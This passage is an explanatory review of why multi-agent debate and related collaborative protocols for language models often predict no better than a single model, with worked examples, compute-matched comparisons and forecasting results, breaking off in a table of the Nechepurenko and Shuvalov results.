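# Why Multi-Agent Debate and Other Collaborative Protocols Often Predict Less Accurately Than a Single Language Model

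## What are these protocols, and what counts as a prediction task?

A large language model is a program that answers requests by producing text one small piece, or token, at a time. Since 2023 researchers have built many systems in which several running copies of such models exchange messages before returning one answer. Each copy is an agent, with its own instructions and text to read. A protocol is the set of rules for what each agent reads, when it writes and how the final answer is produced. In the best-known protocol, multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, trace the idea to human collaboration, where people often decide better after exchanging views. They reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate: 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, though their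 search stopped in July 2025.

A single agent is one model that reads the whole input and answers without messages from other agents. A group of agents takes more computation to run, but on tasks with a checkable answer it is often no more accurate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* describes growing evidence that debate may be no more accurate than single agents, or may be much less accurate. Explaining this result requires describing each system precisely, because systems with the same name can differ in what their agents read.

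### Prediction tasks

A prediction task is a task whose output is a label or a probability that someone can score against a known outcome. The evidence comes from three kinds of task:

- Questions with fixed answers. Two common test sets are GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects.
- Forecasts of real events. The system gives a probability that something will happen by a stated date, and the event later settles the matter.
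- Labels or risks read from records. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) tests diagnostic prediction, for example, and the system in *BLUEmed* (2026) reads a clinical note and decides whether it contains an error.

Writing software and dividing up a search are outside this scope because agents on such jobs split the work, and a group can gain simply by doing more of it at once. Motger and colleagues similarly exclude from debate agents that carry out separate subtasks and only pass along the results.

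### Brier score and log loss

Researchers usually score labels by accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy is a poor score for probabilities because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both round to "yes" and so count the same. Forecasting research therefore uses scores that depend on the probability itself.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

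Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better. The same forecast of 0.8 scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not.

Forecasters get the best expected result on both scores by giving their honest probabilities. If an event has a true chance q, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f². Its derivative with respect to f is 2(f − q), so the expected score is lowest at f = q. A similar calculation shows that expected log loss is also lowest there. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A failed forecast of 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.98 but a log loss of 4.61, and the log loss of a failed forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

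Discussion can change a group's confidence without changing its answer. Suppose each event in a set has an 80% chance of happening, and discussion moves the forecast for each from 0.8 to 0.99. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.20, and the expected log loss from 0.50 to 0.93.

### One question through five protocols

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a math problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the task is to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

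In a single pass, one agent reads the question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, all in one call to the model. If the model misreads "35 fewer", no later step can correct the mistake.

Self-consistency asks a single model the same question several times and takes the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model generates each solution from the question alone, with some randomness in the choice of words and without the other solutions in its prompt. If five samples end in 595, 560, 595, 225 and 595, the system returns 595. The method relies on the idea that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5% to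 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its own text did not improve accuracy, which was 59.9% with the raw probability and 74.1% with the probability adjusted for text length. A plain count needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits labels and numbers better than essays.

In debate, agents read one another's answers. In the treasure-chest example of Du and colleagues, two copies of the same model first answer alone. One sets up the algebra wrongly and reaches 225 by guessing, and the other gets 595. Each copy then receives the other's solution, including the reasoning, and is asked to use it as additional information and answer again. For GSM8K problems, this second prompt also restates the original question, so every agent reads the raw input (the question itself, not another agent's account of it) in every round. In round two, the first agent corrects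 the ruby count to 140 but still subtracts 35 from the emerald count and gets 560, while the second stays at 595. In round three, both answer 595.

No single agent decides the final answer in this protocol. Du and colleagues relied on the agents to converge on one. The agents usually did, but the authors noted that convergence isn't guaranteed and that the shared answer was sometimes wrong. Later work adds an explicit rule. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) and *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) both test a version of this debate that ends in a majority vote over the last round's answers. A protocol like this, in which peers exchange messages and the answer comes from their vote or consensus, is called decentralised.

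Meta-prompting has a centre. Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*, give one model the role of conductor. The procedure is a loop:

1. The conductor reads the user's question, its standing instructions and the full history so far.
2. It either writes a final answer, which ends the process, or names an expert and writes instructions for it between quotation marks.
3. A fresh copy of the same model reads those instructions, and nothing else, and replies.
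4. The program adds the reply to the history and returns to step 1.

The experts are the same model with a different prompt. They have no memory of earlier calls and cannot write to each other, although the conductor may copy one expert's text into another's instructions. The conductor has standing instructions to consult one expert at a time, include every relevant detail in each call, seek confirmation before answering and finish within 15 rounds.

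In the treasure chest problem, the conductor might assign the total to an "Expert Mathematician". If it misstates the problem as "twice as many emeralds as diamonds", the expert returns 175 + 140 + 350 = 665, which is correct for the problem it received. A second expert, given the same misstated text to check the sum, would confirm it. Only the conductor has the original sentence, so neither expert can detect the error. Suzgun and Kalai report a milder version of this fault, in which the conductor sometimes omits information that an expert needs. They also see a benefit in the isolation, which they call "fresh eyes", because an expert that has not seen an earlier wrong attempt is less likely to repeat it.

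Their results with GPT-4 are weaker evidence for consultation than the overall gain suggests. Averaged over eight tasks, accuracy rose from 54.8% with a plain prompt to 72.9% with meta-prompting, but that version could also run Python code. Without code, meta-prompting scored 61.4%, against 59.1% for a single agent given the plain prompt plus "Let's think step by step". On MGSM, a multilingual version of the grade-school problems and the task most similar to the treasure chest example, the plain prompt scored 84.4%, while meta-prompting scored 85.4% without code and 84.8% with it.

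Mixture-of-agents arranges models in layers. In the version that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced, several models in the first layer each read the question and draft an answer. Every model in the next layer reads the original question together with all the drafts from the layer before. A single model in the last layer, the aggregator, does the same and writes the answer that the user sees. In symbols, if x₁ is the question and layer i receives the text xᵢ, the next layer receives

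xᵢ₊₁ = [the outputs of layer i, inside an instruction to synthesise them] + x₁

where the plus sign means joining texts end to end. The last term keeps the question in view at every layer. The instruction warns that some of the drafts may be biased or incorrect, and asks for a refined reply instead of a copy.

For the treasure chest, an aggregator might receive drafts ending in 595, 225 and 560. A vote would end in a three-way tie, but the aggregator can redo the sum from the question, and could in principle return 595 even if no draft contained it. It can also reject a correct answer that most of the drafts agree on.

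The best-known results for mixture-of-agents measure preference, not accuracy. A system of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. This score estimates how often a GPT-4-based evaluator prefers a system's response to a reference response, after a correction for length, and the preferred response may not be correct. The mixture-of-agents paper also reports a smaller test on competition mathematics, where accuracy rose too.

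The table sets the five protocols side by side. Its last column counts calls to a model, for n agents or samples.

| Protocol | What each agent reads | Who gives the final answer | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | The question | The one agent | 1 |
| Self-consistency | The question | A count of the samples | n |
| Debate (GSM8K version) | The question and, after round one, the other agents' answers and reasons | Consensus or a majority vote | n per round |
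| Meta-prompting | Conductor: the question and the full history. Experts: only the conductor's instructions | The conductor | Varies |
| Mixture-of-agents | The question and, after layer one, all drafts from the previous layer | The aggregator | n per layer, then 1 |

### The original results for debate

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three agents and two rounds, using gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. Debate performed best on all six of their tasks.

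| Task | Single agent | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (% correct) | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess move quality (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (% of facts consistent) | 66.0 | not tested | 73.8 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 63.9 | not tested | 71.1 |
| Valid chess moves (% valid) | 29.3 | not tested | 45.2 |

These results launched the field, but they are dated. Each test (arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU) used only a hundred questions. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by four percentage points, but the reported margins of error (3.5 points for debate, 3.9 for the vote) overlap. On arithmetic, the gap is much too wide for sampling error to explain.

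The vote was also a weak baseline because it pooled only three responses, while three agents debating over two rounds write at least six. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports that debate was clearly less accurate than voting when both methods used the same number of responses.

### Why names are a poor guide

Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of "debate". Some authors require the agents to reach consensus, some do not, and others put a judge in charge. *Debate or Vote* (2025) distinguishes three versions. In the decentralised version, each agent sees all the others' last responses. The sparse version has fewer links between agents, and in the centralised version a single agent combines the responses in every round. In this framework, plain majority voting is a debate with zero rounds.

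Other labels also have more than one meaning. Suzgun and Kalai use "multi-persona prompting" for one model that writes a conversation between invented characters in a single text. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) uses "Multi-Persona" for a protocol in which separate agents, an "angel" and a "devil", argue before a judge.

Grouping these protocols loosely misrepresents meta-prompting the most. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, cites it alongside the work of Du and colleagues to support the view that groups benefit from multiple perspectives and from the feedback agents give each other. But in meta-prompting, the experts receive each other's feedback only if the conductor relays it. Results from peer discussion are therefore weak evidence about meta-prompting, and vice versa.

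Tillmann offers a better way to describe such systems, which is to draw each agent as a point and add an arrow wherever one agent's output is visible to another. The drawing also needs a point for the raw inputs, because otherwise it would not show an unusual feature of *BLUEmed*. In that system, two expert agents read the clinical note and argue about it, and a judge then rules using their arguments and the retrieved medical literature, without seeing the note in its prompt. The judge is the final decision-maker, the one agent whose output is the system's answer, as the conductor and the aggregator are in their own protocols. Unlike the judge, the conductor and the aggregator can check what they are told against the original question, which may matter a good deal.

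The methods also differ in how many model calls they make. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), a run of two rounds takes two calls for the single agent, six for a debate among three agents and eight for a pipeline of four. If the debate is more accurate than the single agent, the cause could be the discussion or the four extra calls. An equal-compute comparison removes the second explanation because it limits the group and the single agent to the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens.

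## How often does a single model match or beat a group?

In most published comparisons, a single model does at least as well as the group once it gets some of the extra computation that the group uses. Researchers compare groups with three main baselines:

- **One ordinary pass.** The model answers once, usually after reasoning step by step.
- **Several samples and a vote.** This is self-consistency, often with as many samples as the group has agents.
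- **Equal tokens.** The single agent may use as many tokens as the whole group, on extra samples or on longer reasoning.

The same debate can beat an ordinary pass and lose to a vote. *Debate or Vote* tested groups of five identical agents on seven benchmarks, using two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, averaged the results over the 14 pairs of model and benchmark. A single run had an accuracy of 0.670, debate with two rounds of discussion 0.715, and a vote over five samples 0.747. The apparent gain from debate therefore splits into two parts:

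debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

0.045 = 0.076 − 0.031

On average, voting on five sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, but debating them afterward lowered it by 3.1. The vote counts the answers the agents wrote before reading one another's, so it takes five model calls, while the debate takes fifteen.

Debate did worse than the vote on average, but it beat the vote in six of the 14 pairs and tied in one. More than half of the average deficit comes from Qwen on simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Without that pair, the deficit is about 1.6 points. Both models did worse in longer debates. Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds of discussion to 70.5% after five, which is below its single-run average of 72.1%. Llama's average also fell, but it stayed well above its single-run average.

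### What a debate costs in single samples

A vote with one sample per agent uses fewer tokens than the debate it is compared with, because the debating agents also read and write in later rounds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as the debate.

Suppose the prompt has c tokens and each response has ℓ tokens, so that one sample costs c + ℓ. A debate has K agents and T rounds, counting the first answers as round one. The agents write KT responses in total. In each round after the first, every agent also reads K − 1 messages of ℓ tokens each. The whole debate costs

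KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

tokens. Dividing by the cost of one sample gives

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ).

Here r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k = 6 + (1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5) = 9, so this debate should be compared with a vote over nine samples, which uses the same number of tokens. Du and colleagues used a vote over only three samples.

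Token use rises quickly as a debate grows. The debates in *Debate or Vote* had five agents and three rounds by this count, so each used as many tokens as 35 samples if r is again 0.5. If agents reread every earlier message instead of only the last round's, token use grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five agents over five rounds would then use as many tokens as 150 samples instead of 65. The formula counts tokens read and written equally, although model providers usually charge more for tokens written.

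The measured increase in token use depends heavily on the system's design and on the baseline. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as their single-agent baselines.

Within months of the first debate results, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reported a rerun of the GSM8K experiment by Du and colleagues. The rerun used the same prompts and three agents, but tested all 1,319 problems instead of 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

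| Responses per problem | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary pass) | 76.7 | – |
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Debate beat the three-sample vote by less than a point. When both methods used the same number of responses, debate trailed, first by 2.1 points and then by 5.2. Matching the number of responses still favours debate, because its later responses need longer prompts. If r is 0.5, the six-response debate uses as much compute as the nine-sample vote and trails it by 5.0 points.

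### Results across many benchmarks

The next studies go beyond a single grade-school mathematics test. Smit and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare debate with other methods on seven question sets, and reported each method's results at its best settings. No method was the most accurate on all seven. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the debate protocol of Du and colleagues scored 64%, against 60% for both a single agent and self-consistency. On clinical questions from MMLU, it scored 73%, against 76% for the single agent and 78% for self-consistency.

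Picking the best settings after seeing the results overstates the accuracy of any method with many settings. Smit and colleagues therefore also chose each method's settings using other datasets of the same kind. With these settings, every method except the angel-and-devil debate beat the single agent on medical questions. On the other questions, the single agent beat every method except the angel-and-devil debate and self-consistency. They concluded that debate may not be inherently worse than the alternatives but is harder to tune.

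In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, which makes 36 settings per method. They compared each debate, which used about six model calls, with a single answer given after the instruction "Let's think step by step". No debate method did significantly better than the single answer in more than 20% of the settings, and the angel-and-devil debate never did. Many of the remaining results were ties.

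Their results also depend heavily on the wording of the baseline prompt. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with a bare question and 80.7% with one added sentence instructing it to work step by step. The debate protocol of Du and colleagues scored 74.7%, about nine points above the bare question and six below the step-by-step prompt. Across all five methods and nine benchmarks, debate beat GPT-4o-mini's bare-prompt score in 34 of 45 cases, so the gains that earlier papers reported over a bare prompt were probably real.

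Self-consistency was even harder to beat. Zhang and colleagues could apply it to seven of the benchmarks, but not to the programming tasks, which have no single answer to count. With GPT-4o-mini, a debate method had a higher average than self-consistency in only three of 35 comparisons. Two of those were on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the best debate method scored 75.9% and self-consistency 74.0%. Adding agents or rounds rarely changed the outcome. These debates used copies of one model, and debates that mixed two models did better.

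GPT-4o-mini and the other three models are old by now. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang et al., 2026) used the somewhat stronger GPT-4.1 to compare six multi-agent systems with a single agent. The study ran each system three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks in reasoning, programming and tool use. All systems had the same tools and step limits, but the study did not equalise tokens.

EvoAgent, which generates its agents with an evolutionary algorithm, was the only one of the six groups to beat the single agent. It averaged 79.70% against the single agent's 76.65% and led in all three runs. The other five groups trailed the single agent by 1.71 to 8.76 points. About two-thirds of EvoAgent's lead comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles, on which it scored 94.6% and the single agent scored 78.3%. EvoAgent also used fewer tokens than the single agent on that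 benchmark, so extra computation cannot explain that part of its lead.

Plain debate trailed the single agent by 1.96 points overall and used 1.39 times as many tokens. Its largest gain over the single agent was 9.67 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Without the two programming benchmarks, it trailed by about 3.3 points. It also beat the single agent on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, by 66.7% to 63.1%, with little more than a third as many tokens.

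The ranking also changed with the underlying model. Fu and colleagues ran a smaller test on GAIA, using 165 questions that call for web searches and other tools. With GPT-4.1, three of the six groups beat the single agent, the best by nine points. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, all six scored lower than the single agent. Each result came from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the group that led by nine points with GPT-4.1 trailed by almost five with Qwen3-32B.

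Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's November 2026 audit combines nine studies, including *Debate or Vote* and those by Smit, Zhang and their colleagues. Across 358 comparisons with an ordinary pass by a single model, the groups' accuracy was 0.032 lower on average. Across 474 comparisons with a vote or with a single agent limited to the same resources, it was 0.042 lower on average, and the groups were no more accurate in 74% of them.

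Those two averages cover different sets of comparisons, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of changing the baseline. In the five studies that reported both an ordinary pass and a vote for the same model and benchmark, the vote was more accurate by an average of 0.036, with each study weighted equally. Groups beat the ordinary pass in 123 of the paired comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the vote. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is typical. By the audit's figures, its groups were 0.007 less accurate than one pass and 0.041 less accurate than a five-sample vote.

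Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit also applies a stricter rule, which counts a win for the group only if the baseline used at least as much of the resource in question. A group that beats a baseline that used less may have won only because it used more, though losing to such a baseline clearly shows no gain. By this rule, 51 of 516 group configurations were ahead, 356 were not, and 109 remained undecided.

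These figures don't estimate how often groups win in general, because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits of earlier claims. Zhang and colleagues also supply half of the comparisons with an ordinary pass. Without their results, the average deficit against an ordinary pass falls almost to zero, at about 0.005, and the deficit against the stronger baselines falls to 0.029. However, groups did worse than the stronger baselines on average in all eight studies that used a vote or a shared resource limit. In the ninth, groups did better by an average of 0.020, but that study contributes only two configurations, and its figures come from published plots of accuracy against cost.

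Papers that introduce a method also tend to report better results than later tests do. One method in the audit gained 0.089 over the baselines in its original paper but lost 0.024 in a later evaluation.

### Tests with equal tokens

Few of these studies gave both sides the same number of tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a test on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. A debate among five copies over three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The estimated difference between debate and voting was −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5, so the experiment found no gain from debate but could not exclude a small one. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens, and the interval for that difference (−11.8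 to −2.8) excludes zero.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, equalised a different resource, thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. Prompts and final answers did not count towards the limit. The single agent could use the whole budget on one line of reasoning, while each group had to divide it among its members. Tran and Kiela had an information-theoretic reason to expect the single agent to win, provided it makes good use of everything it reads.

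They tested five group designs:

- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, a separate worker handles each step, and an aggregator gives the answer.
- **Subtask-parallel:** a planner sets independent subtasks, workers solve them side by side, and an aggregator combines the results.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each read the full question, and an aggregator combines their replies.
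- **Debate:** two agents answer and criticise each other's answers, and a judge picks the better result.
- **Ensemble:** several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The questions came from FRAMES and the hardest part of MuSiQue. Both contain multi-hop questions, such as where the director of a particular film was born, which require a chain of facts to answer. Tran and Kiela used four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set.

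| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

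The single agent has the highest average at every budget from 500 tokens up. Its lead over the best group is three points at 1,000 tokens and almost zero at 10,000. At 10,000, however, the systems no longer used equal numbers of tokens, because the budget is a ceiling and the single agent usually stopped far below it. On FRAMES at that budget, a single Qwen3-30B agent used 1,307 thinking tokens and scored 26.3%, while the parallel-roles group used 4,850 and scored 27.1%.

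The single agent most clearly outperformed the groups on MuSiQue with the DeepSeek model. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 40.7% using 519 tokens, while the best group scored 33.4% using 996.

At 100 tokens the result reverses, and four of the five groups beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela give this little weight because the budget is too small for useful reasoning in any system. Much of the groups' lead also comes from the Gemini models, which did not keep to the limit. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% as a single agent with a reported 84 thinking tokens, and 64.9% in debate with 317. The two open models kept to 100 tokens in every design, and debate's average lead for them is only about two points, compared with eight across all four models.

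Gemini 2.5 Pro is the main exception at larger budgets too. On MuSiQue, its debates beat the standard single agent at every budget, with 47.0% accuracy against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens, for example. Tran and Kiela attribute this to the programming interface, which does not enforce budgets evenly. Google describes the thinking budget as a guide rather than a hard limit, and a group makes several calls, each with its own allowance. At the 5,000-token setting, the reported thinking tokens were 1,526 for the single agent and 4,644 for the debate. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, its accuracy rose to 45.5%, within the margin of error of the debate's.

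This explanation does not account for every result. On FRAMES with a budget of 500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% alone and 66.0% in debate, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. Debate used fewer reported thinking tokens (315 against 494), but its visible reasoning was longer (roughly 687 tokens against 373). Because the two counts conflict, nobody outside Google can tell which system did more thinking. The open models' results are therefore better evidence of how the systems compare at equal budgets.

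Debaters in this experiment also shared less with each other than those of Du and colleagues. They returned only a final answer, and the printed critique prompt gives an agent its opponent's answer without any reasons. Sharing more might have improved the results, but it would have used more of the budget.

Groups still solved some problems that the single agent missed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue and a budget of 1,000 tokens, only the sequential group was right on 72 questions, and only the single agent was right on 124. The group's reasoning considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. This sometimes led the group to the right answer, but it also led it away from the conditions in the question.

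Tran and Kiela found one condition that favoured the group when they deliberately damaged the models' written reasoning before the final answer. Qwen3-30B normally scored 26.0% alone and 22.9% in the sequential group. Replacing 70% of the reasoning tokens with random ones lowered the single agent's score to 20.0% but the group's only to 22.5%. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens or added irrelevant sentences. A group may therefore help when a single agent's reasoning is corrupted, but only if the damage is severe.

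### The record for meta-prompting

There is little evidence on how well meta-prompting works, and most of it comes from the tests that Suzgun and Kalai published with the method in January 2024. They compared their system with a plain prompt, a step-by-step prompt, two prompts that give the model an expert identity, and multi-persona prompting. Without access to Python, it beat a single step-by-step pass by 2.3 points on average. None of these baselines used voting or had the same token budget as meta-prompting.

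These baselines use much less computation. If the conductor consults three experts, the run takes seven model calls: three by the experts and four by the conductor, which rereads the growing history each time. A seven-sample vote would be a modest baseline for such a run. On GSM8K, a six-sample vote raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 8.6 points over a single pass. GPT-4 would probably have gained less on easy problems, but even a small improvement could match a gain of 2.3 points. Voting would not work on all of Suzgun and Kalai's tasks, which included writing sonnets.

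Among the designs tested with matched budgets, the closest to the conductor are Tran and Kiela's two designs with a planner, which writes instructions for other agents much as the conductor does. With a budget of 5,000 thinking tokens, these designs averaged 38.6% and 39.6%, against 42.7% for the single agent. But their planner fixes all the steps in advance, whereas the conductor chooses each consultation after reading the previous reply. The sequential design also bars its aggregator from solving the question itself, which the conductor can do.

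## Does discussion improve forecasts of real events?

Discussion among language models has made their forecasts of real events only slightly more or less accurate, and most tests used too few questions to measure changes that small. An agent can often recognise a correct solution to a mathematics problem when another agent shows it one, but nobody can check a forecast of 70% until the outcome is known. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence about whether 70% was right.

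### One exchange among three forecasters

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran the most direct test. They used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. One question asked whether new US unemployment claims would exceed 220,000 in a particular week. Each group had three agents and followed the same steps:

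1. Each agent read the question, the rules for settling it and a short research report, then gave a probability with reasons.
2. Each agent read the other two forecasts and their reasons, then gave a new probability. The prompt told agents not to feel obliged to change their forecasts.
3. The median of the three probabilities served as the group's forecast, both before and after the exchange.

Mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other groups contained three copies of one of these models, and each model handled about a third of the questions. The research reports came from comments by Metaculus users, which Gemini condensed into three separate pieces of information per question. In the shared condition every agent read all three pieces, and in the distributed condition each agent read a different one.

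The table gives the log loss of the group's median. A negative change is an improvement, and p is the probability of a change at least this large if discussion had no effect.

| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Mixed | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| One model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
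| One model | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Discussion helped the mixed groups by about 4%, but only one of the two gains is statistically significant. That result is fragile because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The same groups' Brier score improved from 0.162 to 0.153 (p = 0.014), which also narrowly misses that threshold.

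The groups of identical models did slightly worse after discussion, though chance could explain both declines. In the shared condition, nearly all of the decline came from the Gemini groups, whose log loss rose by 0.052. The GPT-5 and Sonnet groups barely changed.

Schneider and Schramm did not directly test whether mixed groups gain more than groups of copies. If the changes for the two kinds of group were independent, the gap of 0.040 between them in the shared condition would be about 2.5 standard errors, and the gap in the distributed condition would be about 1.1. Mixed groups may therefore have an advantage, perhaps because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

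The experiment is even weaker evidence about pooling information. Schneider and Schramm expected discussion to help most when each agent held a different piece of information. But the information did not significantly improve the first-round forecasts, so the agents may have had little useful information to pool. Compared with no report, a full report lowered log loss by 0.038 for the agents in mixed groups (p = 0.33) and by 0.008 for the others (p = 0.83).

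### What the comparison leaves out

Since the models and reports stay the same before and after, the change in this experiment measures the effect of reading other forecasts and revising. The baseline is the median of three independent forecasts, so the experiment does not show whether the group beats a single model.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that the median of five samples from a model generally forecasts better than one sample. A group that improves on its members' median forecast has therefore probably also beaten its average member, but it may still trail its best member. Three copies of Sonnet had a log loss of 0.437 before any discussion, against 0.481 for the mixed groups after discussion. This comparison isn't fair, because the Sonnet figure covers only 67 of the questions, which may have been easier, and the published results don't include a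 fair comparison.

Discussion also raised the number of model calls from three to six. Schneider and Schramm did not test whether six independent forecasts would have done as well.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared ordinary debate with a single pass on 375 questions. Debate did not improve the Brier score (0.202 against 0.201 for the single pass), although it put the right outcome above 50% more often (73.9% against 66.7%).

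### Splitting the Brier score into calibration and discrimination

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents on 100 questions from Polymarket. On this prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract serves as a probability. Every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could look up a market's description and past prices but could not search the web, and all the events were settled after the model's training data ended. The designs were:

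- **Independent ensemble:** three agents forecast separately, and the system averages their forecasts.
- **Debate:** three agents read one another's forecasts and revise them over two rounds.
- **Orchestrator:** a planner splits the question among three specialists and combines their replies.
- **Pipeline:** one agent researches, the next analyses and the last forecasts.
- **Consensus:** three agents revise until their forecasts lie within 0.05 of one another, for at most three rounds.

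Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. One may state probabilities that are too extreme, while the other may fail to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Murphy decomposition, from a 1973 paper on weather forecasting, separates these faults. It sorts N forecasts into K bins by their probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. If bin k holds nₖ forecasts with an average probability of p̄ₖ, a share ōₖ of its events happened, and a share ō of all events happened, then

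Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + (1/N) Σ nₖ(p̄ₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

The first term is the uncertainty of the questions, which is the same for every forecaster. The second is the calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The third is discrimination (also called resolution), which is large when events in the high-probability bins happen much more often than events in the low-probability bins. Low calibration error and high discrimination both improve the score. The equation is exact when all forecasts in a bin are equal and approximate otherwise.

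Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives 0.5 every time has no calibration error and no discrimination, so the score is 0.25. Another forecaster gives 0.8 to fifty events, of which 40 happen, and 0.2 to the other fifty, of which 10 happen. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a discrimination of 0.09, so the score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If discussion then pushes the forecasts to 0.95 and 0.05, discrimination stays at 0.09 because the events are still sorted into the same two groups. But the calibration error rises to 0.15² = 0.0225, and the score worsens to 0.1825.

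The results of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov were as follows. The uncertainty term was 0.249 throughout.

| Design | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
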